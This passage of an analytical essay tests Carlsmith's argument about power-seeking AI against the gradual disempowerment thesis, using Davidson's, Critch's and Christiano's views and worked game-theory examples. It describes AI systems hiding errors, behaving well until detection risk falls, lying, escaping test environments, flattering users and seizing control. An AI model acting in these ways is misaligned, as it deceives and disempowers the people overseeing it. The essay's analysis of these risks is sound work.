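Even if people notice the problem, someone has to want to correct it. Carlsmith describes how serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps global bans. He gives examples of people holding back from technologies they had incentives to pursue. High-profile accidents helped lead countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, a change he thinks may have done more harm than good. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and people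 have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

Human cloning is the most encouraging example for anyone worried about delegation, because people rejected it without a disaster. If people can refuse to clone humans on moral grounds, they might also refuse to let machines judge appeals. But people give up very little by refusing to clone humans, whereas a government that gave up automated administration would lose its benefits every year. Nuclear power shows that people will sometimes give up a lot, but accidents helped persuade them. Delegation might never produce anything as striking as a reactor accident. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could cause harms that people do not easily recognise and undermine their usual ways of changing course.

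Carlsmith uses climate change, a known problem that people failed to correct, to argue that early warnings about misaligned AI may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments started paying attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, emissions were still a growing problem. But the people who profited from emissions, or did not want to pay for reducing them, were enough to delay a solution, even though carbon dioxide does not seek power or hide from anyone.

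So a problem can persist without any resistance from the technology. At the benefits agency, the company that sells the system would resist a change, and so might a finance minister who had already spent the savings. Carlsmith is still right that, other things being equal, a problem is easier to correct if the technology is not intelligently trying to prevent correction, but it does not follow that people will correct it.

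### A trillion dollars of damage in a growing economy

Premise 4 also requires the power-seeking to have a high impact, and Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage as the threshold. That threshold is easy to apply to events like hurricanes and pandemics. But in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy grows, so it is unclear what the damage would be.

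Suppose people control 90% of a world economy that produces $100 trillion a year. After decades of delegation, output has tripled to $300 trillion in constant prices, but people control only 40% of it. They are a third richer, with $120 trillion instead of $90 trillion, but their share of economic influence has fallen by more than half.

Whether people have suffered damage depends on the comparison. They have gained $30 trillion a year compared with their own past, but they control $150 trillion a year less than if the economy had grown just as much and they had kept 90% of it. That shortfall is 150 times Carlsmith's threshold. Estimates of disaster losses normally compare the outcome with what would have happened without the disaster. But much of this growth might not have happened without delegation, so a world with the same growth and no loss of influence may not be the right comparison.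 Accounting can't settle this without a decision about whether losing influence is itself a loss.

Carlsmith offers the trillion dollars only as an illustration of high impact, so one could replace it with a threshold for influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some things to measure:

- AI's share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make
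- how much money AI systems spend without supervision
- how complex laws have become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them

They acknowledge that disempowerment is difficult to measure, partly because there is often no outside standard for how well a system such as a state or a culture serves people. They do not propose a threshold at which any of these measures should cause alarm.

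A new threshold would also leave in place premise 4's requirement that misaligned power-seeking be the cause. AI systems could make 95% of major corporate decisions without meeting that requirement. Likewise, if automated lenders made the same honest mistake and caused a $3 trillion recession, they would exceed the threshold for financial damage without having sought power.

The damage threshold in premise 4 matters more than the year 2070 does. People would put up with delegation partly because of growth, so it is no accident that a gradual loss of influence would miss the threshold. Early warnings and the wish to avoid very costly mistakes, which are Carlsmith's reasons for doubting premise 4, offer little protection against a process that makes most people richer. For the same reason, his 65% in favour of premise 4 can't be used to estimate how likely such a process is.

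Delegation could also make the damage in premise 4 worse. Carlsmith notes that AI systems could more easily take control of automated factories, laboratories and weapons than of ones that need human workers. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after deployment because openly seeking power was not yet worth the risk of detection, while people gave it more to do. AI agents acted beyond their authorised scope in 2026, so AI systems might still gain power in the way premise 4 describes, as well as through delegation. A benefits agency that had dismissed its caseworkers would struggle to cope with such a system, even if delegation alone had done the agency no measurable harm.

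## Whether aligned AI systems would prevent the loss

If an agency's AI system is honest and tries to do what the agency wants, the agency can also ask it for advice. Before the minister lays off another hundred caseworkers, she could ask whether anyone would still be able to decide claims without the system in five years. Claimants could have their own assistants to explain the rules, draft objections and write to members of parliament. With this much help, people should be able to see a loss of influence coming and prevent it. If humanity still lost its influence for good, the most likely explanation would be that the systems were not aligned, and premise 3 already covers the difficulty of building aligned systems.

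The strongest reply to Kulveit and colleagues is probably that aligned AI systems would prevent the loss. The AI researcher Tom Davidson argues for this in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes after a couple of days with their paper.

### Why alignment might be enough

Davidson argues that people will own the machines and can have AI invest for them. If AI systems earn wages, those wages may fall to the bare cost of running the systems, because it is quick to make more of them, and the systems would then have nothing left to save. As long as people have most of the money, he argues, they also decide which songs and ideas find a paying audience. In politics, he suggests, everyone could have an AI system that represents their interests.

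He finds it hardest to imagine how the people at the top would lose power. He estimates that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the dominant states. If they had solved alignment, they could have truthful advisers far more intelligent than any human, and he doesn't see why they would compete so fiercely, or let their culture drift so far, that they lost control. He concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misalignment or leave power with a small group of people. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if AI is aligned, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

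Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he thinks refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Someone who follows a good doctor's advice makes fewer medical decisions herself but gets more of what she wants. Because the process would be gradual, people could also study it as it happened and respond with AI help, whereas a sudden takeover might leave them no time. This last point is weaker than it looks, because the agency without caseworkers had years to notice what it was doing, but each round of dismissals made it more expensive to change course.

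The reply is also partly circular, because we can infer misalignment from lasting disempowerment only if aligned systems would have prevented it, which is the point in dispute. Even if the inference is sound, the misalignment may not be the kind in Carlsmith's premise 3, which is about systems that seek power against their designers' wishes. An assistant might tell people what they like to hear, including that relying on it more is harmless, only because its training rewarded pleasant answers. Most people would call this assistant misaligned even if it never tried to gain anything, but premise 3 could be false in a world full of such assistants.

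Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive in this middle ground, where AI systems are persistently somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. To give the idea its best chance, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular markets. To compete at all, people have to use superintelligent systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends and pass on the rest. He finds this coherent but doubts that anything so extreme would happen. However, the systems in his story may be seeking power. Money is one of Carlsmith's examples of power, and a system that diverts nearly all of the proceeds to itself seems to be trying to get it, so the flattering assistant is a clearer example of misalignment without power-seeking.

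Davidson also suspects that the middle ground would not last. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans, would work on alignment for years. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they were so badly aligned that they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. He leaves open a third outcome, in which systems neither sabotage the research nor care whether it succeeds. Alignment might also get so much harder as AI becomes more capable that even millions of systems could not keep up.

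### One user or many

So far, "alignment" has meant that a system does what somebody wants, but an economy full of AI systems involves many people. In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger proposed a framework that sorts cases by the number of people with a stake and the number of AI systems. One person with one system is the *single-single* case. In the *multi-single* case, several people share a system, as when doctors, managers and patients want different things from the software that decides who is treated first. The *multi-multi* case involves many people and many systems, and each system may do exactly what its own user wants. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is largely about the multi-multi case.

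In a footnote, Carlsmith says that his report is about single-single and multi-single delegation, which he describes as aligning the behaviour of AI with the intentions of a designer or a set of designers. He notes that Critch thinks multi-multi delegation should be the focus, but disagrees. He says he would feel "*substantially* better about the situation" if people solved single-single alignment, but he doesn't argue the point there.

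The footnote makes a weaker claim than the reply needs. He could feel much better about a situation and still think it dangerous, and the six premises do not depend on single-single alignment being enough. The footnote affects how much risk he would expect outside the premises. Another of his footnotes shows that an aligned system can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose Bob wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, and he builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even when his efforts backfire or kill Bob. A company could be in a similar position if it wanted market share and had an AI system that faithfully pursued it.

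Critch set out his side in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which contains an early version of the production web story. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course no matter who carries out which step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If you distract one of them, he will catch up with the others, and it makes little difference who walks in front. To stop one person from going, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than his.

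Critch tells the production web story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces managers before engineers, and in another it replaces engineers first. In one, automated companies abandon the banks because the banks are too slow, and in another the banks automate too. All of the versions end the same way, because competition keeps pushing companies towards more automation. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular system or company may not be enough. He still calls that kind of work "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary" alongside efforts to reduce competitive pressure itself.

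His story is not a clean test of whether alignment would be enough, because the companies in it are misaligned. Their real objectives are opaque products of training, and even the board members cannot tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. If the systems were aligned, the boards could ask them and get an honest answer. A fully automated firm can trade with other automated firms as quickly as anyone and still pay its profits to its shareholders, so automation alone does not explain why the owners come to harm. Aligned systems could still harm people who own nothing, and they could still cause harm that the owners can see but cannot prevent alone. For example, a thousand companies may each use up a little farmland and drinking water while doing exactly what their shareholders asked.

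### Aligned with whom?

Kulveit and colleagues say that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if people manage to align AI with a given user and developer, because they will voluntarily grant AI more and more power.

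A co-author of the paper suggested in a comment on Davidson's post that the two sides meant different things by "aligned". On a fairly common meaning, an aligned system does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. The co-author thinks that gradual disempowerment could happen with such systems, but not if "aligned" meant something like carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Davidson replied that this cleared things up but that he still disagreed. Even with the common meaning, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

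Much of their disagreement beyond the definition concerns whom the AI systems will serve. The co-author expects the systems of governments and large companies to be aligned with the institutions rather than with the people nominally in charge of them. The person at the top of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. If the American government's systems serve the state, officials will end up signing whatever the systems produce. If the systems serve the president personally, the country will have become a personal dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist.

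Davidson asked why the people in office would not see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why a system that served the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. But a benefits agency can have helping claimants among its formal aims and still reward every manager for closing cases cheaply. An AI system that learned the agency's aims from its records would find more evidence for closing cases cheaply than for helping claimants. To align the system with the claimants, somebody would have to decide that their wishes should prevail, and the agency, not the claimants, buys the system.

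Participants in the exchange often conflate whether aligned systems would notice that people were losing influence, whether their users would then want to act, and whether any user could succeed alone. Alignment helps a great deal with noticing the loss, but much less with making users want to act or enabling one to succeed alone.

### Would people notice?

A truthful adviser can only answer the questions people ask it, and whether AI is disempowering people is hard to answer from the available figures. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that measures of AI adoption do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job. Aligned AI could conduct many of these interviews, so it might well make the trend easier to see.

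There may also be no adviser willing to raise the subject. In one of Davidson's scenarios, AI companies stop offering truthful answers on certain topics because those answers make them look bad, and eventually deceive even their own staff about it. He does not think this is very likely, because AI will have to be truthful wherever users can check its answers, and that may carry over to other topics. Employees will also have good reasons to want truthful systems for their own use.

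Another commenter wondered why truthful AI would help political leaders who already appoint and listen to bad advisers. Davidson thought the answer depended on the outcome. Advisers would presumably warn people who were about to die, but they might say less about a future that was merely much worse than it could have been. This suggests that relative disempowerment would be easier to miss than absolute disempowerment.

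David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, also cited the landowning aristocracy in an interview with Robert Wiblin, and pointed out that the aristocrats could see what was happening. He added that kings went from absolute power to being figureheads. If these comparisons are fair, noticing a loss of power is not enough to prevent it.

A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England tried to rule against Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power because they had seen what happened to kings who resisted. The commenter thinks the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover. This is a good objection to using kings as an example of a gradual process.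 But it does not support the view that noticing the loss of power would be enough to prevent it, since Charles and James knew that Parliament wanted their power.

The same commenter thought that a milder process, persuasion, had also played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, aristocrats read them because they were good, and some aristocrats sincerely came to agree with them. AI that produced most of the culture might similarly persuade people to give it power. But few writers were as witty as Voltaire, so the French court had to put up with his opinions, while AI could produce equally entertaining work for any cause. Groups that wanted people to stay in charge might therefore be able to compete even if they had only a small fraction of the money.

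### Would users want to stop it?

An assistant can help people get what they want, but it can't make them want to keep their influence. The co-author who replied to Davidson argued that whoever makes most of the culture shapes what people later ask for. The co-author's example was anonymous social media accounts run by people with hardly any money, which influence some of the richest people in the world. Davidson pointed out that people would own and control the AI systems that make culture. Another participant replied that people already produce clickbait for money, and would tell their AI systems to produce more of it.

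In Davidson's own, more elaborate scenario for how people might stop caring, AI is profitable, so people adopt beliefs that justify using it. They come to think that AI systems deserve a share of the world's resources whatever they do with them, that it would be fine for AI to succeed humanity, or that nothing more than 20 years away matters. People who disagree use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Those who join in despite their doubts feel awkward and change their minds. Most people choose assistants that play down the danger, and treat warnings from the remaining sceptics as personal attacks.

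He gives a reason to doubt this story, which is that large cultural changes often happen because an older generation dies, and people with advanced medicine might live for a very long time. One commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, when they stop working and lose touch. Mass immigration can also change a culture quickly, and the commenter thinks spending much of one's time with AI systems would have a similar effect.

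The loss might also be a deliberate bargain. Another coauthor of the paper imagined a ruler or business owner who reasons, in effect, that he will be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI can have everything. Nobody has deceived him, and his AI system is doing what he wants. Each such bargain puts pressure on reluctant people to make the same one, because they need power in the short term to have any in the long term.

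Alignment in the common sense, where an assistant does what its user wants, may even work against the reply. If a user tells such an assistant to stop mentioning the long-term effects of relying on it, it will stop. An assistant that kept raising the subject might serve her better, but she would probably switch to another product. The thumbs-up ratings from Claude's users also support this. So people could end up using assistants that don't warn them, even if they had built some that do.

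### Two companies that both want to keep control

The trend may continue even if everyone notices it and wants to stop it. Suppose two insurance companies, Alder and Birch, each earn $100 million a year, and people make the final decisions about prices and claims at both. Each company's owners would give up $20 million a year to keep people in charge of their own company.

A company that hands these decisions to AI can work faster and charge less. If only one company does so, its profit rises to $150 million and its rival's falls to $40 million. If both do, competition passes the savings on to customers and each earns $100 million again. The results below are in millions of dollars a year, with Alder's first, and count human control as worth $20 million to the owners.

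| | Birch keeps people in charge | Birch hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps people in charge** | 120, 120 | 60, 150 |
| **Alder hands over to AI** | 150, 60 | 100, 100 |

Whatever Birch does, Alder does better by handing over. It gets 150 instead of 120 if Birch keeps people in charge, and 100 instead of 60 if Birch also hands over. Birch faces the same choice, so both hand over and end up with 100 each, although both would have preferred the 120 they started with. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

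Suppose each company has a perfectly aligned AI adviser that can predict every number in the table. Alder's adviser will warn that both companies are about to give up something their owners value. It will also correctly advise Alder to hand over its decisions whatever Birch does, and Birch's adviser will tell Birch the same. When both companies follow this advice, nobody has ignored a warning, and neither system has sought power or misled its owner. We would find nothing to correct if we looked only at what each company's system did for its owners.

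The result depends on how much the owners value human control. They would keep it whatever the other company did if they valued it at more than $60 million a year, and hand it over whatever the other did if they valued it at less than $50 million. In between, each company would keep people in charge if it expected the other to do so. At $55 million, for example, keeping control is worth $155 million to Alder if Birch also keeps it, compared with $150 million for handing over. Honest advisers would be most useful in this range, because they could reassure each company about the other's plans.

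Davidson criticises the paper on this point. He wants examples of things that would harm people, such as no longer producing food, and an analysis of how strong the incentives to do them would be. He suspects that in concrete cases the pressure would be weaker than people's reasons to resist it. The example of the invented insurers doesn't show whether he is right, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much a company would lose by keeping people in charge. His request is reasonable, and the answer probably differs between, say, advertising and air defence.

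The same table describes a choice between a safe but slow AI system and a faster one that is less well aligned. One of the paper's authors told Davidson that this was his main worry. People might know how to align AI, but competition could prevent them from doing so if it cost too much. That version fits premise 3 fairly well if the less aligned systems seek power. The insurers' problem does not fit it, since all of their systems are aligned and people lose control anyway.

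### Could they make a deal?

Alder and Birch would compete in the same market every year, and Davidson thinks this kind of repetition matters a great deal. His argument is about American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the big AI companies, but the same reasoning applies here. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side can promise to keep people in charge for as long as the other does. If Alder breaks the promise, it earns an extra $30 million a year until Birch finds out and responds. After that, Alder is $20 million a year worse off than if it had kept its word.

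If Alder's owners count each year's money as worth 10% less than the previous year's, the deal holds as long as Birch responds within four years. If Birch takes five years, cheating is more profitable. Four years is a long time to overlook a rival that has automated its decisions, so the repeated game is a serious argument for Davidson's side, and AI systems that monitor compliance would strengthen it. The argument fails if Birch goes bankrupt before it can retaliate, or if a year's advantage puts Alder so far ahead that retaliation no longer hurts Alder.

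An agreement is also less likely to last when more parties have to keep it. Suppose each company has a 98% chance of keeping its promise in any given year, and that one breach ends the agreement. The agreement's chance of surviving the year is about 96% with two companies, 67% with 20, and less than 2% with 200. Davidson expects the number to be small, since few states and few companies lead in AI. Arguing against himself, he counts hundreds of senior company staff, owners and government officials who would have to agree, and notes that the checks and balances in democracies make agreement harder.

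The companies would also have to decide how to share the gains. A deal would make Alder and Birch $40 million a year better off in total, and either could pay the other up to $20 million and still come out ahead. If Alder believes it has the better technology, it may demand $19 million. One of the paper's authors observed that no split is clearly correct. Aligned advisers don't remove this difficulty, because each bargains for its own side.

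A government could end the insurers' dilemma by fining a company more than $40 million a year for handing over these decisions. Each company would then do better to keep people in charge, whatever the other did. But governments also compete with each other. In one of Critch's versions of the production web, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Two countries can be in the same position as Alder and Birch, with no government above them to impose a fine.

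Davidson suggests that people who object to all this could protect themselves by having aligned AI invest their savings, and so keep their share of the world's wealth. He thinks they might own less than 1% of it in total, and would lose any vote on how to use the rest. Their savings would also depend on the state. One participant in the discussion remarked that someone with a job can survive the theft of her savings, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. The same participant said that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Another replied that the law would restrict AI investors at least as much, so these rules would favour the few people with access.

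AI might help countries trust promises that they otherwise could not. For example, each could let the other's systems check that it was keeping people in charge of its army. But Davidson points out that a convincing check might require one country's AI to inspect all of the other's code and training data, and the second country would worry that the AI would pass on what it learned. Each country would need to verify the other's inspector before letting it in. Strong commitments might even require handing full military power to an AI system that would enforce the agreement, which would be hard to accept for countries trying to keep people in control.

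## Premises 5 and 6: scale, permanence and catastrophe

If countries cannot make such agreements work, people might keep losing influence until hardly anyone has any. That outcome resembles premise 5, the claim that ~all of humanity ends up permanently disempowered. But premise 5 also includes a cause, and premise 6 is about a particular kind of disempowerment, so whether they cover a loss of influence through delegation depends largely on their wording.

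### What has to scale

Premise 5 begins "Some of this power-seeking will scale", where "this" refers to the unintended power-seeking in premise 4. Carlsmith makes the reference explicit when he gives his probabilities, writing "this misaligned power-seeking". In his abstract, he writes more loosely of "this problem" scaling to the full disempowerment of humanity, but the problem there is still that misaligned systems seek power.

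So premise 5 would be false in a world where people had permanently lost all their influence through delegation alone. Its 40% credence is conditional on premise 4 and therefore doesn't apply to such a world.

Premise 5 is harder to apply when delegation and power-seeking both contribute. Suppose humanity counts as disempowered once people control less than 10% of what happens in the economy and the state. Delegation takes 60 percentage points from them and misaligned systems take another 35, which leaves 5%. Neither would have been enough alone. Premise 5 holds in this case if power-seeking only has to push people below the line, but not if it has to be enough by itself. Carlsmith does not discuss which reading is right. The first reading helps his argument, since he could say that some systems would probably be misaligned in any world with that much delegation, and premise 5 would then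 cover most of the futures that worry Kulveit and colleagues. It still would not cover a future in which people lost control through delegation alone.

### Many small failures

A defender of the six premises can point out that Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single system to take over. He says each decision to deploy might add only a little risk, but the misaligned behaviour of many uncoordinated systems can add up to a catastrophe that no one system caused. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it. On this view, premise 5 already allows for a gradual loss of power across thousands of firms and ministries, with nobody in charge.

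This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the six premises describe a robot coup. But it doesn't bring delegation under premise 5, because only misaligned power-seeking counts toward the total in Carlsmith's account. Ten thousand systems that each hide a few errors to keep their contracts would count, but systems that do their work well and hand it back on request would not, however much influence people had lost by the end.

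Carlsmith comes closest to the other case when he describes a point at which the human position seems to him "tenuous". At that point, nearly all of the most capable APS systems are seeking power in misaligned ways, and those systems drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. Delegation could bring about the second condition without the first. Carlsmith does not say how worried he would be then, and much of his disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about that question.

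To illustrate how small failures accumulate, he cites the second of the two scenarios in *What failure looks like*, in which influence-seeking systems make themselves useful until people could no longer recover if many of the systems failed at once. Christiano adds a version without destruction, in which military leaders give an order, find that nobody carries it out, and run into the same problem when they try to respond. This is plainly misaligned power-seeking, so the example fits premise 5.

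Christiano's first scenario, in which machine learning achieves whatever people can measure, looks much more like delegation. A country that slows down falls behind, and appearing prosperous is one of the systems' goals. Carlsmith does not cite this scenario in discussing accumulation, which might suggest that he left out slow loss of control.

However, the first scenario is not pure delegation either. Late in the story, automated companies manipulate their customers and capture their regulators, and automated police forces hide their failures. One section in a summary of the discussion about Christiano's post is headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. Some of these systems would therefore meet Carlsmith's definition, since they actively try to gain or keep influence because their objectives are faulty. Christiano sees no clean line between a system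 whose stand-in goal has broken down and one that was never pursuing that goal. Carlsmith could fairly claim a large part of the first scenario for premise 5, but not a world in which each system does what its user asked.

### Correction without an adversary

Even if premise 4 holds, premise 5 might not, because people could notice that a system is seeking power in unintended ways and stop it. Carlsmith calls this correction and thinks it might well succeed, partly because wanting power is very different from having it. He describes what a misaligned system would need and the obstacles it would face. Very few of those obstacles would hinder delegation.

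| What the system needs | What stands in the way of a power-seeking system | How a system gets it under delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It has to steal, invest or sell, against competitors | Its owner gives it a budget |
| Computing power | Others want it too, and chip factories cost billions | Its owner buys it |
| Access to computer systems | It has to get past the cyberdefences of its own time | Staff give it an account |
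| Factories, laboratories and weapons | It has to take control of them from people | Institutions install it to run them |
| Social influence | It has to manipulate public debate or back politicians | People ask it for advice |
| Secrecy | Governments, banks and laboratories monitor what happens, and factories are hard to hide | It has nothing to hide |

A system that has to overcome all of these obstacles might fail at any of them, so premise 5 is well short of certain. But the obstacles give no reason to expect delegation to stop short of full disempowerment, because people remove them as they delegate.

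The last row also works in people's favour. When a ministry hands a task to software, there is a contract, a budget line and usually a press release, so anyone who wanted to stop the process would know where to look and would not have to outwit anybody. The difficulty is motivating people to stop it.

Carlsmith expects "warning shots" from power-seeking AI. Weak systems are bad at judging what they can get away with, so some will lie, break out of test environments or take resources while people can still easily stop them. He worries that these warnings will become rarer as systems improve, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people would detect. People might then conclude they had fixed the problem.

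Something similar could happen with delegation, but for a more innocent reason. The early warnings would be mistakes, such as an automated lender turning down good customers, and the natural response would be to build a better lender. As the systems improve and make fewer mistakes, the case for relying on them gets stronger, so correcting errors speeds up the loss of influence.

Carlsmith also warns of remedies that treat only the symptom. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. The equivalent for delegation would be a law requiring a human to sign every dismissal. A company could comply by paying one person to sign 400 of them a day.

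Some of the responses Carlsmith expects after a serious failure would work against both power-seeking AI and gradual disempowerment. A law reserving certain decisions for people would help, as would an international ban, whether or not the banned systems were seeking power. A product recall would not work against both, since gradual disempowerment may involve no defect to repair. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures, including limits on what AI systems may decide or own, and a tax on AI revenues to pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps. If only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies may become those whose populations have the least influence.

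Carlsmith thinks a lasting solution would require changing at least one of the problem's basic causes: the difficulty of making APS systems safe, the strong incentives to deploy them anyway, and the number of people in a position to take that risk. Progress on safety would not reduce delegation and might encourage it. The other two causes matter as much for delegation as for power-seeking, so coordination between countries and companies would be the most useful step against both.

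When correction would be too disruptive, Carlsmith considers whether people could share power with the systems instead, for example by confining a misaligned system to one domain. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and doubts the arrangement would last, since a misaligned system with long-term goals would keep trying to expand its share. Such a division would clearly be easier to maintain under delegation. If people kept the courts and the army and left freight and farming to machines, no machine would be trying to take over more. Competitors and budget offices might push to give machines more control, but people have resisted such pressure before.

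### What makes a loss permanent

Premise 5 requires a permanent loss of influence, and most losses of influence in history have not lasted. A sceptic can therefore argue that if the AI systems do not resist, people can take back their influence whenever they want it enough, so the loss was never permanent. If something does resist, the sceptic can add, it must be the AI systems, and that is power-seeking, which Carlsmith's argument already covers.

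In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave three reasons why mass delegation could be impossible to undo. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI systems, which he likened to employees, and said it would then be too late to go back. People would have no other options, the collective system would be much more powerful than they were and could clearly stop them, and almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, by which he meant mostly machines, would not want to go back. This supports the sceptic more than it refutes him, because two of the three reasons depend on what the AI systems could do or would want. Only the lack of other options could make the loss permanent if the systems did nothing to prevent a reversal.

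Even a small but steady chance of recovery makes a permanent loss of human influence very unlikely. If people have a 1% chance each year of regaining their influence, the loss has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

But the yearly chance of recovery need not be constant. If it starts at 1% and halves every ten years, there is an 86% chance that people never recover. This can happen without anyone resisting, as long as going back gets harder fast enough and for long enough. If the chance stopped falling at 0.1% a year, people would eventually recover, though it might take about a thousand years.

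Lost skills, like those of the dismissed caseworkers, are one factor that could lower the chance each year, but on their own they seem more likely to cause a delay than a permanent barrier. Books, records and recordings would survive, and AI systems that did not resist could teach the skills. A society that decided to train judges and engineers again could probably have them within a generation.

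Dependence is more serious, because every attempt at reversal causes some immediate loss. If automated farms fed twice as many people as human farmers could, shutting them down suddenly would leave at least half of those people without food. People could take the work back gradually over decades, but several successive governments would have to pay for it, and each would be tempted to leave it to the next.

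That leaves resistance from people and institutions. The sceptic's argument has a gap here, because it assumes that whatever resists must be an AI system seeking power against its designers' wishes. Suppose a city's police force consists largely of machines, which its designers built to keep order and which have done so for years. A crowd occupies the town hall to demand human police, and the machines clear the building, as they would for any other occupation. In effect, the system has defended its own position, but it did what its designers intended, so this is not misaligned power-seeking under Carlsmith's definition. Kulveit and colleagues fear something like this on a national scale, where people would lose revolution as a last resort.

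The sceptic can answer that somebody gave those orders. If the mayor can still tell the machines to stand aside, the mayor has kept some power, so humanity as a whole is not powerless. If the citizens can vote the mayor out, they have kept some too. A population that votes every four years to leave things as they are, in elections that could change them, still has influence and is choosing not to use it.

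The case for permanence therefore needs a situation in which people who want to go back can't, even though no machine is pursuing its own goals against them. People being content is not enough. Competition between countries could produce such a situation. Each country might be free to return to human administration and human soldiers, but it would then be dominated by one that did not, and there is no worldwide vote in which all of them could go back together. States would face the same problem as the insurers. Davidson's point about repeated games applies here too, since states would have many chances over centuries to reach an agreement. A very long-lasting loss without power-seeking is therefore possible, but nobody has yet shown that it is likely.

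Kulveit and colleagues think their scenario could plausibly end in human extinction. That loss would be permanent without any continuing effort to keep people from regaining power, because nobody would be left to try. Absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need to live, therefore meets the condition of permanence much more easily than disempowerment in which people remain comfortable.

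### When some people keep their power

An obvious end point for delegation is that AI systems obey a few owners who direct the companies and a few officials who direct the army, while everyone else lives on what those few choose to hand out. A defender of the six premises will say that this is a different problem. Humans still rule, so the case falls outside Carlsmith's estimate.

If a thousand people hold all the power in such a world, more than 99.9999% of humanity has none, which satisfies the "~all" in premise 5. The case still falls outside the premise, again because of the cause. The owners and officials took the power, or it fell to them, and their machines followed instructions.

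It is fairer to judge by what those thousand people can really do. In some European monarchies, a child could inherit the throne, and a regent governed until the child was old enough. A child king with honest regents has power in the sense that they will carry out his orders, but he doesn't know what to order. The founder of an automated company may understand it well enough to overrule its systems when they are wrong. Her grandchildren may know it only from summaries that the systems write for them. They could still give any order they liked, so they would have more power than anyone else alive. But they might not really be directing the company, and unlike the king, they would not become more able to do so with time.

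A powerful few would also have rivals, and a ruler who follows every recommendation from his AI system to avoid defeat could not safely have kept the control he gave up. But an agreement to limit delegation is more likely to last with fewer parties, so the fewer people hold power, the better their chances of stopping any further loss of it. Full disempowerment through delegation is therefore more plausible where power is spread over many competitors than where a handful of people already hold it.

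Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the existing debate mostly concerns AI concentrating power among a small group of humans. They ask readers to also consider that people might effectively hand over a great deal of power to the AI systems. The two could happen in sequence. Most people might lose their influence to a few owners and officials within a generation, and this stage would matter most to nearly everyone alive. Over the following century, those few or their heirs might lose that influence without anyone in particular gaining it. Premise 5 would not cover either stage.

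### Disempowerment that nobody imposed

Carlsmith gives premise 6 a credence of 95%, but he does not think that people must always stay in charge. He wants to avoid disempowerment that is "*imposed* on us by artificial systems we've lost control over", and when he restates the premise, he calls the disempowerment "unintentional". He thinks sharing power with AI agents, especially conscious and cooperative ones, might turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately, knowing what they are doing and why.

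A seizure of power by a machine would be both "imposed" and "unintentional", but a loss of influence through delegation fits only the second word. No artificial system imposes it, and people choose each step without choosing where the steps lead. Such a loss therefore falls within Carlsmith's concern if being unintentional is enough, but not if it must also be imposed. His reasons favour the first reading. He says the point is to avoid losing control before people are wise enough to understand what is at stake in the different paths and to choose between them. Humanity would miss that choice whether it lost control gradually or in a war.

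People choose freely when they vote, buy things and sign contracts, but a series of free choices can lead to a result that every voter would have rejected. Suppose a country of three equally large groups votes separately on whether to hand its courts, its army and its economic policy to AI. Each group supports two of the handovers but objects so strongly to the third, a different one for each group, that it would reject any package that included it. All three measures then pass with two-thirds of the vote, although every voter would have rejected them as a package.

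| | Courts | Army | Economic policy | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | For | For | Against | Against |
| Group B | For | Against | For | Against |
| Group C | Against | For | For | Against |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Fails 3–0 |

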